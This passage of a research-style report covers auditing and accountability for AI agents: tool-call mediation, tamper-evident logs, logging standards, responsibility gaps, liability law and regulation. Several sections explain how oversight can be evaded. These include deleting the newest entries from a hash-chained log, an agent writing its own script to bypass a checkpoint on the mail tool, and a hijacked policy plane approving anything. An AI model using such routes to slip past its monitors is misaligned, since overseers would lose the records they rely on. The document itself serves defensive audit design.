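
In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a simpler system with a mediation point between the agent's tool request and the tool. Their program extracts all the text from a request, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. Nian and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with *AEGIS*, use the results as evidence that agents can be made auditable with little overhead.

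Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, which included attempts to steal data and use tools without permission. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. Aegis also signed each record and linked it to the one before, which meets the strictest of the four integrity grades described earlier.

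Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but it could still miss a fair number of others. If it missed 6% of such attacks, it would still block 48 in a row about one time in 20. That estimate holds only if future attacks resemble those in the set, but real attackers would study the program and look for requests it doesn't recognise as risky.

The false alarms could matter more in daily use. With only six of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Suppose it is 1.2%, and a task takes 20 harmless calls, each with the same independent chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one interruption is

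$$1 - 0.988^{20} \approx 0.21$$

so about one task in five would stop for no good reason. If employees got used to approving these calls without reading them, the approvals in the record would become much weaker evidence.

The test measured blocking and speed, and no investigator used Aegis records to work out what had happened in a disputed case. The records contain most of what an investigator would need, including each tool's full arguments and output, the time, the decision and any approval. Because approvals are recorded, an auditor could check whether the approval rule was followed, which they couldn't tell from the office agent's log. But Aegis records only the immediate executor and the session, not the full delegation chain. Tallam's design records the chain but has only been tried in simulation, and no published test combines the two designs.

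### Signed records can still be incomplete

Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash-chained log breaks the chain, but deleting the latest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Tallam deleted one record at random from each of 2,000 logs, and the chain revealed the deletion in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the deleted record was the last one. Someone trying to hide an email could choose which records to delete, and could escape detection every time by removing the newest ones.

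The remedy is to regularly record the latest entry somewhere the log's owner can't change it. Tallam detected every deletion this way. In practice, new entries aren't covered until the next such record is made. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, found up to several hundred entries at a time that came after the latest signed checkpoint.

Crashes can also remove the newest log entries. Shaw studied a program that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and saves the decision to a database before answering. If it can't save the decision, it gives no answer. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected the program and the services it relied on. The tests used 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the log exactly once.

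For comparison, Shaw used a common database setting that confirms a record before writing it to disk. With this setting, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every log still passed its integrity check. If one of those decisions had approved a $450 refund, the customer would have the money, and an auditor would find no sign that anyone had authorised the payment or that a record was missing.

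The log can also contain approvals that the agent never acted on. In Shaw's main runs, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. A cautious client would have refused to act in all these cases. An auditor who treated each "allowed" entry as a completed action would count emails that the agent never sent. The auditor also needs the mail gateway's record to establish what the agent did.

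A standard would also have to specify what a client does when it receives no answer, as well as the format of the log. The client can refuse the call, or it can go ahead and leave a marker in a local file. The product that Shaw tested goes ahead by default. Two companies could install the same software with different settings and keep records of very different value to an auditor.

Delay is a weak objection to any of these designs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes another architecture built from planes. All its checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 millionths of a second, mostly to verify signatures. Limited volume is a more serious problem. Shaw's program adds entries to a customer's log one at a time, so it could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while keeping 99% of delays under half a second. A company with 1,000 agents that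 each made a call every ten seconds would need 100 decisions per second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, and saving entries in batches could raise the limit, but each entry would still have to reach the disk before the agent acts.

### Formats for the record

When a task passes through three companies, an auditor needs to combine the records of all three. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to do this in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Each participant keeps its own records. The user's software records the request and any approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the outside service records what it received. The task carries a shared identifier, as well as the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they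 are acting for, so that an auditor can join the records afterwards.

A service would record each request it received rather than the agent's description of it, so an auditor could find requests missing from the agent's own log. The draft treats the agent as a program driven by an unpredictable process and doesn't require it to have any particular internal parts.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz also distinguish two kinds of proof. *Attestation* ties a record to the software and settings that produced it. A *transparency log* is an append-only list that issues receipts, so that nobody can later deny a record existed or show different auditors different versions. An agent's operator could attest a record honestly and then lose it, or promptly register a false one, so a demanding auditor would want both kinds of proof.

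TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, concentrates on the first kind of proof. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that it uses security features in processors to produce a signed record of the software that ran, the policies applied, the types of data involved and the tools used. This record could show that a company ran the approved version of its agent with the approval rule switched on, but not that the rule was good or that the approved version had no bugs. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others, sells this kind of protected computing. Nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE code library in ten weeks suggest interest, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the number of users could be far lower.

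The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used protocol, does less for auditors. A July 2026 release let companies decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems, using the identity provider they already have for staff. But MCP still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. An auditor could therefore establish that an agent was allowed to use the customer database, but might not be able to find out what it looked up.

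OpenTelemetry's logging conventions could fill part of that gap, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry traces have no hash chain or signatures, so someone could alter them undetected. A company could copy the traces into a protected store, which would reveal changes made after copying but not before.

Roboticists had a similar idea before language-model agents existed. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores its sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. The box was meant to help investigators find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Recording internal state goes further than recording actions, but it depends on the machine having internal states that someone can interpret. In a robot built on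 NIST's design, the box could store the map and the current plan, while in an end-to-end learned system it could store millions of numbers and perhaps a display that the planner doesn't use.

| Proposal | What it standardises | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Linked records from users, agents and services | First version of an individual draft, with an expiry date of 19 November; no IETF working group yet |
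| TRACE | Hardware-backed evidence of what ran | Introduced in June; the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August |
| MCP | Connections between agents and tools | In wide use, without a logging standard |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Names of log fields | Still under development |
| Ethical black box | A data recorder inside a robot | Research proposal, with a draft open standard for social robots from 2022 |

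These proposals overlap, and none of them covers everything an auditor needs. Some drafts also conflict. Shaw describes one IETF draft that would require a record before any denied or high-risk action. Another draft's author thinks software that only observes an agent should generally let the agent continue when recording fails. An auditor would prefer the first rule, but a hospital whose agent orders urgent supplies might have good reason to want the second.

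### Is there a common set of parts yet?

The enterprise architecture that Yu and colleagues published in October 2026 is the most direct attempt to find one. They extracted 77 items from their 11 sources, merged them into 44 capabilities and assigned each capability to one main responsibility out of ten. They then mapped a published agent design that was not among the sources onto the ten responsibilities and did not need to add an eleventh. They also built an agent that analyses investment portfolios, which needed seven of the ten.

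This is encouraging but weak evidence. The ten responsibilities cover everything from business planning to computer hardware, so a component that fitted none of them would be surprising. For an auditor, it matters more whether each component fits only one responsibility, because a component that fits several has no single stated duty to check it against. Yu and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence of the architecture's applicability, not its completeness.

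Tallam's design is a harder test because several of its elements span more than one of the ten responsibilities. Its network plane enforces the reasoning plane's limits on which services an agent can reach, a job that Yu and colleagues divide between the part that controls access to the system and the part that runs tools. Tallam's identity plane spans the same two parts, since one establishes who the agent is and the other attaches credentials to a particular action.

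The two designs also distribute authority differently. In Tallam's, only the reasoning plane makes policy decisions, and the other planes carry them out. Yu and colleagues deliberately avoid centralising authority. Their tool-running part checks permission again just before acting, because circumstances may have changed since an agent made the request. If an email went out after its approval had expired, an auditor working under Yu and colleagues' architecture would suspect the part that runs the mail tool, which should have checked again. Under Tallam's, that part may have correctly followed an instruction, so the auditor would turn to the reasoning plane.

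A regulator who required one of these divisions in 2026 would be choosing between competing design ideas with almost no evidence about which works better. The designs differ much less on records. Yu and colleagues, Tallam, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz all want each part to report its own actions and something else to link the reports. Tallam and the IETF draft both include the full delegation chain. A standard for the record could require this information without specifying which part should make each decision.

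### What a boundary record leaves out

With an excellent audit record, an investigator could read the office agent's email, confirm that the employee approved it, follow the chain of permissions and check the signatures, but still not know why the model put the customer's address in the message. Tallam states that the architecture governs actions and not the model's behaviour, so an agent that makes poor but permitted choices will go on making them.

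If the record includes the exact text the model received, the investigator can still use it to help work out why the model acted as it did, by running the deletion test from the previous section.

Software can mediate an agent's actions only at the points exposed by its *runtime*, the program that runs the model and its tools. According to Tallam, every runtime exposes the moment when a tool call goes out, few expose the formation of a plan, and support for the steps in between is inconsistent. Agents can also bypass a mediation point. An agent that can run its own code might write a script that sends email directly, and the checkpoint in front of the official mail tool would record nothing. A network rule that blocks every route except the mail gateway would stop the script. This is a good reason to have enforcement outside the agent as well as checks within its runtime.

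Concentrating decisions in one place also gives attackers a target. Someone who took over Tallam's reasoning plane could approve anything. An auditor might notice that the recorded decisions didn't follow from the rules, but only if the attacker couldn't also forge the records. The keys that protect the records therefore need to be kept outside the plane.

Most companies could probably afford to store everything. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls a day and each call includes 200 kilobytes of text, the inputs alone come to 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. Each call often includes the whole conversation so far, so much of that text is repeated, and a company could store the repeated parts once.

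Privacy is harder to deal with. A complete record of the office agent's work would contain every customer file it had read, creating a second copy of data the company is supposed to protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, which require companies to limit the personal data they keep. They suggest redaction and restricted access, but have not established which methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

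One compromise is to keep a fingerprint of each text in the permanent log and store the text itself separately for a shorter time. If the recipient complained a year later and still had the email, an auditor could check whether it matched the fingerprint. But if the company had deleted the customer file and the rest of the model's input, nobody could rerun the call to find out what had led the model to include the address.

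## Does finding the faulty part settle who is responsible?

Suppose the company did keep the customer file and the model's full input. An auditor reruns the call and finds that the retrieval tool returned the whole file and the model copied the address from it into the email. That finding alone doesn't show who was to blame or who should pay. Five parties contributed: the employee who approved the email, the company that deployed the agent, the agent's developer, the language model's provider, and the retrieval tool's supplier.

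### Cause, fault and liability

A party *causes* a failure, in the simplest sense, if the failure would not have happened had that party acted differently. All five parties meet this test. A party is *at fault* if it did less than it should have, given its duties and what it could have known. A party is *legally liable* if the law can make it pay compensation or penalize it. Only some laws require fault for liability.

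| Party | How it contributed | When it would be at fault | How it might be liable without fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (user) | Approved the email | She had time to read it and didn't | Rarely, since her employer usually answers for her |
| Company (deployer) | Gave the agent access to whole files | It knew the task needed one line | As her employer, or under its contract with the customer |
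| Agent developer | Passed everything retrieved to the model | It ignored a known risk of disclosure | As the maker of a defective product |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that copied the address | Its tests showed such leaks and it warned nobody | Under a law that makes it answer for its model's actions |
| Tool supplier | Returned the whole file | It had promised to return only the requested fields | As the maker of a defective component |

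A company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, and an employee can be at fault without owing the customer anything. Someone can also be at fault without affecting the outcome. If the supplier never tested its tool, it was careless, but that made no difference to the email if the tool returned exactly what the agent requested.

### Too many people, or nobody

Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computing makes it unusually easy for no one to be held responsible. One reason is the problem of *many hands*, where many people build and run a system and each person's contribution may look too minor to blame. Nissenbaum discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its failures involved software errors, missing hardware safeguards, unhelpful error messages and a manufacturer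 that was slow to believe reports of the overdoses.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally hold someone responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control what it would do. If a machine keeps learning from experience, its manufacturer and operator may both have too little control to be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill. Many language models don't learn after release, but the argument still partly applies to them, because nobody can predict everything they will write.

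In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the distracted operator but not Uber. Elish's argument applies if an operator takes more of the blame than her control over the system justifies, even if she isn't innocent.

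Several philosophers reject the idea that learning machines must leave a gap in responsibility. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complex the technology is. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), thinks that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases. A company that can't predict each email its agent sends can still foresee that some will disclose too much, and it chose to deploy the agent anyway. That is a good reason to make the company take precautions and pay for the harm, but a less convincing reason to blame it, because a company that took every sensible precaution against a rare failure may not deserve blame.

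Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). These are gaps in culpability, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in officials' ability to answer to the public, and in *active responsibility*, which means knowing beforehand what one has a duty to prevent.

A standard division of parts could help most with active responsibility and with many hands. If the standard requires the agent to request only the fields it needs and the retrieval tool to return only those fields, neither firm can assume that the other will filter the data. Nissenbaum's own remedies included modular design, independent auditing and clearer standards of care. A standard would help much less with Matthias's problem, because defining the model's place in the architecture doesn't make the model predictable. But the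 standard could at least assign someone the duty to test the model and limit what it can do.

A standard could make the crumple-zone problem worse. If human approval is one of the standard parts, the record will show the employee's name beside the word "approved". Suppose she has to approve 300 emails a day and needs two minutes to check each one properly. That is ten hours of work, so she can't do the job the standard gives her. To be fair to her, the standard would also have to specify what an approver sees and how much time she gets.

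### Architectures that allocate duties by role

Some reference architectures assign roles to the people and companies around a system as well as dividing up its software. NIST's *Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (SP 500-292, 2011) defines five actors. A *consumer* uses a cloud service, a *provider* supplies it, a *carrier* transports the data, and a *broker* manages or combines services on the consumer's behalf. An *auditor* independently assesses the service's security, privacy and performance. Auditors can do little without access, so NIST also repeats a recommendation that federal agencies' contracts should allow third parties to assess a provider's security controls.

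The duties depend on what the consumer rents. A company that rents bare computing capacity controls the operating system and everything that runs on it, so it manages the user accounts for its own applications. If it rents a finished application, the provider controls nearly everything. The architecture describes what each actor provides and leaves open how to build it. A similar scheme for agents would give more duties to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers than to one that rents a complete agent. It would not prescribe a planner or a memory for either.

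ISO 26262 requires carmakers and suppliers to negotiate the division of responsibilities for each project. Before they develop a part together, they sign a *development interface agreement*, which names a safety manager on each side, lists the activities each company will carry out, and specifies the documents they will exchange. In the earlier braking example, the agreement should show whether the carmaker or the monitor's supplier had to check for a shared radar. If neither had to, the investigator has found a gap in the planning.

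*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes a reference architecture called ARIA for groups of agents in finance. For each of six capabilities, ARIA specifies who does the work, who answers for it and who advises. The business unit that runs an agent consults risk, compliance and legal staff, then sets the agent's permissions and answers for them. Internal audit checks the result but never operates the controls, so it doesn't have to judge its own work. ARIA also requires evidence that human oversight "remains competent rather than ceremonial", including regular practice on realistic cases, which addresses part of Elish's concern.

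Naming each company's role doesn't fully settle who is responsible, because one company can have several roles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, defines a deployer to include a developer that uses or operates its own system. Agreements between companies also don't normally bind outsiders. The customer whose address leaked never signed the contract between the agent's developer and the tool supplier, so neither firm can use it to send her to the other.

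### When every agent complies

Every part can also meet its own duties while the whole system produces a bad result. Suppose a bank uses two agents to assess loan applications, one to check income and the other to check payment history. The bank tests each agent for equal treatment by comparing how many applicants it passes in two groups of 100.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the income check | 60 | 60 |
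| Passes the payment-history check | 60 | 60 |
| Passes both | 50 | 30 |
| Passes at least one | 70 | 90 |

Both agents pass the test perfectly, but if a loan requires both checks, the bank approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. This could happen if many people in group B with good incomes arrived in the country recently and so have short payment histories, while many with long histories have retired on small pensions.

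The discrimination comes entirely from the combination. If the bank instead approved anyone who passed at least one check, the same decisions by the same agents would favour group B, by 90% to 70%. An auditor could inspect either agent forever without finding the problem. (Whether such a gap is unlawful depends on the country and on whether the bank can justify the rule.)

The counterexample that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give is somewhat different. Each of their agents lowers an applicant's score when the evidence is uncertain. Leaving out random error, the score is

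$$\hat{r} = \mu - \lambda s$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated creditworthiness, $s$ the uncertainty and $\lambda$ the agent's caution. Take two applicants with an estimate of 0.5, an agent with a caution of 0.3, and a pass mark of 0.4. The applicant with a long credit record has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.41 and gets the loan. The one with a thin record has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.305 and doesn't. The agent still passes its local check, which requires only that people with the same *score* get the same decision.

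This shows that a check on each agent can miss an unfair result, but the unfair result doesn't depend on having several agents. One agent alone would disadvantage people with thin records, and a better check on that agent would reveal it. The two-agent bank is harder to audit because comparing each agent's pass rates across groups reveals nothing.

The researchers also simulated 200 such agents assessing two equally creditworthy groups. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without a single local violation. When software monitored the overall gap and reduced the agents' authority, the gap stayed at 0.052. The size of the increase in the first simulation means little, because the agents were programmed to become steadily more cautious. The second simulation also favoured the monitor, which could measure the gap directly and without delay. The researchers present both results as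 illustrations, not as estimates of what would happen in a bank.

Permissions have the same problem, as with the agent that may both read a confidential report and email outsiders. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, add that each handover between agents is a possible gap in accountability. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a mathematical result that checking whether a collective decision procedure leaves such gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. If that belief is right, no general test can be quick for large systems, but a bank with two agents could still check every combination.

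They respond by assigning the joint result to someone. In the loan example, a named manager would have to monitor final approvals by group and answer for the decision to require both checks. This is probably the best solution available, and a reference architecture could include it. The architecture would have to name an owner for the joint result, since a list of parts and their duties wouldn't cover it.

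### Naming one answerable party

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who is responsible, whatever happens inside the system. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which could be the carmaker or the software developer. This applies whether the vehicle uses 20 modules or one neural network. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle's driving safe and legal. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence for the way it drove, and regulators can take action against the entity.

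Compensation is handled separately, under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible for the accident, so the victim doesn't have to wait for engineers to agree on whether the radar was at fault. In 2025, when the government brought forward its plans for pilot services, it was aiming to have the 2024 Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

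Three members of the US House of Representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For the office agent, that seems to mean the model provider, even though another firm built the agent and the company gave it too much data. The American clause focuses on the model, whereas the British entity is responsible for a whole car, including parts from other suppliers.

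The word "unintended" could also make what happened inside the system relevant in court again. If the agent had instructions to include full contact details, the provider might argue that the model did what its user intended. The customer's lawyer would then need the exact text the model received.

Other American proposals divide responsibility differently. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents.

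A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, goes furthest on catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. It would let victims claim compensation from the model's developer without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, it would also void contracts that require other companies to reimburse the developer.

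The main argument for such rules, apart from helping victims, is that a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, as a Lawfare article on tort law explains. The incentive works only if the named party can reduce the risk. A model provider can train its model to be more careful with addresses, but it can't see which customer files a company has connected to the agent, and the company can't retrain the model. For the office agent, it would usually make more sense to name whoever puts the whole system into service, because that party can change suppliers, restrict access or switch the agent off.

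### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI systems, even if they took reasonable care. It also has rules that help claimants who can't see inside the product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and products sold earlier stay under the old rules.

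Suppose a homeowner buys an agent that controls her heating. On a January night, a weather tool reports an outdoor temperature of 23°F (−5°C). The agent reads the 23 as Celsius, concludes that the evening is warm and turns off the heating. The pipes freeze and burst, and repairs cost €20,000.

The homeowner can claim from the agent's manufacturer. She can also claim from the maker of the weather tool if the tool was a defective component that made the agent defective, and the agent's manufacturer had built it in or agreed to its connection. Components include software and some digital services. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The weather company has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the company received from the agent's manufacturer.

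She still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is several million log entries.

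The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include a legal requirement to keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

An agent that turns off the heating on a freezing night would probably fall under the third presumption. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the homeowner to prove, even after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so the law still leaves a version of Matthias's gap.

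These rules let the homeowner win without discovering the confusion over units. They help much less in the two earlier examples, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. A breach of privacy or discrimination doesn't by itself give rise to a claim. The person whose address leaked would instead have to claim under the GDPR, which requires the company that controlled her data to compensate her for harm from an unlawful disclosure unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The loan applicants would have to rely on discrimination law.

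### When the faulty part still matters

After the agent's manufacturer pays the homeowner €20,000, it will want to recover some of the money from the weather company, and the exact fault will then matter a great deal. If the tool's documentation specified Celsius, the weather company supplied a defective component. If it specified Fahrenheit, the manufacturer should have converted the number. If it gave no unit, both companies have an argument. A standard interface that required a unit with every measurement would settle most of this from the record. Some contracts prevent recovery anyway, because the directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company.

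Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable to the victim, with each party's share based on its actual contribution to the harm. That would make this kind of evidence even more valuable, because a company that can't show what its supplier's part did could end up paying for the harm that part caused.

Engineers also have to look inside the system to repair it, but they don't have to settle who was to blame. They could add a unit to the tool's output, make the agent reject numbers without one, or forbid the agent from turning off the heating when the indoor temperature is below 10°C. The last rule would also protect the pipes from many other mistakes. The two-agent bank could fix its problem by changing the approval rule, without altering either agent.

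Claims that depend on fault need the most detail. Under the AI LEAD Act, as congress.wiki reproduces it, a person who alleges a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. That is difficult for someone who doesn't know how the product works. The design requirements in a published reference architecture could help here, largely independently of logs. If the architecture required every measurement to carry a unit and the manufacturer had left the unit out, the homeowner's lawyer could cite that requirement as an example of a safer design.

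She would have a harder time proving negligence. Her lawyer would know from the missing conversion which team to question, but would also have to show that the team should have caught it, perhaps by pointing out that two other customers had already complained about cold houses.

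## What do regulators ask for, and would a compulsory architecture work?

The homeowner's lawyer could cite a missing unit only if a published architecture required it, and official backing for that architecture would help her argument. The EU, NIST, the Australian Government and the UN's vehicle regulators all have rules or programmes that bear on auditing autonomous systems, but as of December 2026 none requires developers to divide an agent into particular parts. Australia comes closest, with a recommendation to its own agencies. For decades, the US military has pressed its suppliers to use standard architectures, and its experience gives some idea of what a mandate could achieve.

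### Europe's logging duty

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies individual fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

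The office agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act reserves that category for listed uses and certain regulated products. But assessing people's creditworthiness, as the two-agent bank does, is a listed use. The bank's duty to have logs begins on 2 December 2027, and the duty for AI built into regulated products begins on 2 August 2028. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, moved both dates back from those in the original Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards before the rules applied.

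Two of those standards concern logging. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft shared by the European and international standards bodies, defines common logging capabilities and an information model for log entries. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) builds on it for the purposes of the Act, covering how to identify the events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and what to document. No chapter covers dividing the system into parts. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European text contains the mapping to the Act that gives companies following the standard a presumption of compliance. Neither text was final in June 2026. The shared standard is due to be published on 14 June 2027, which would leave the bank less than six months to apply it.

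Annex IV of the Act also requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe its architecture, including how the software components build on or feed into each other. The bank in the loan example could choose any design, but it would have to disclose that it used two agents and how it combined their results. An auditor could then test the combination, which caused the discrimination.

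### NIST's work on agents

NIST publishes standards and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. Its February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The stated goals are secure adoption, interoperability and American leadership, and do not include auditing.

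The identity work is more useful to auditors. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. Their draft includes an agent architecture diagram, labelled as an example. The standards they are considering, including MCP and OAuth, mostly concern connections and credentials. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The project would start with agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not cover every link in a delegation chain.

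NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* explains why identity matters for accountability. Many people give an agent their own login. If the employee in the office example did that, the mail server would record her name whether she or the agent had sent the email. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The post also warns that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents keep asking for permission. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

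NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to single agents and to groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) offers a draft outline for predictive systems but none yet for agents. (The project got its new name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

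Companies have not been asking NIST for a compulsory design. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters wanted implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a think-tank review of the more than 80 substantive comments, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. Their request covers a mediation point but not the model's internals.

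### Australia's addendum and the rules for cars

The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI sets out what the government's own agencies "must" and "should" do. Agencies must make a human accountable for agents' decisions, maintain oversight and explain how the system decides. They should set up an *orchestration layer*, which delegates tasks, assigns roles and manages errors, and a mechanism for managing memory, with rules on what agents may store and for how long.

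These are recognisable internal parts, but the addendum doesn't specify their form. The orchestrator may be a layer of software or another agent, so a single language model could perform most of the system's tasks. To explain decisions, the addendum suggests, among other methods, prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and keeping the output. As with the driving models, such text can match an action without having caused it. The advice on memory is to capture the prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. This is more useful for auditing, because an auditor needs that material to rerun a call.

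UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detected a collision or a severe failure. The UN chose these entries mainly to show whether the person or the system was in control. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 of them, each timestamped. UN Regulation No. 160 covers the crash recorder that stores speed and other data from the last seconds before an impact. If Uber's car in Tempe had carried only these two devices, the NTSB would have known that the system was driving and how fast, but not that the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

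| Rule or programme | What it mainly fixes | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Records | Law, applying from December 2027 |
| Draft European and international logging standards | Records, and the process for choosing them | Drafts |
| NIST's agent standards initiative | Interfaces | Voluntary |
| Booth and colleagues' identity project | Interfaces and records | Concept paper |
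| NIST's agent overlays | Security controls, which are partly process | Planned |
| Australian Government's addendum | Process and records; two parts recommended | Applies to government agencies |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Records, performance and process | Binding where countries apply it |

### What became of earlier architectures

The draft US Army standard that listed 4D/RCS as mandatory would have prescribed robots' internal parts, mainly for integration and reuse. The Army's later interoperability profiles for ground robots, first issued in 2011, instead standardised the messages between a robot, its attachments and its controller, and did not require 4D/RCS nodes inside the robot.

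The profiles drew on the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), which a US defence working group began in the late 1990s and later passed to the engineering body SAE. It was meant to let the military control different vehicles from one station and replace one supplier's sensor with another's. JAUS originally named components, such as a "primitive driver" that moves the vehicle in response to basic commands, and defined the messages each component had to accept. It deliberately left the technology inside to the builder. It had three levels of compliance, for messages between whole vehicles and control stations, between computers, and between components. A supplier could meet the outermost level and keep everything inside the vehicle proprietary. JAUS lasted because the Army wrote the profiles into contracts, such as the one for its Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II.

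The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, had no such customer. It wanted software agents from different companies to find one another and cooperate. Its specifications described a directory of agents, a service for managing them and a language for their messages. Researchers used the specifications widely, particularly through an open-source toolkit called JADE, but companies never supported them as much as FIPA had hoped. In 2005 the work moved to a committee of the IEEE, the engineering association.

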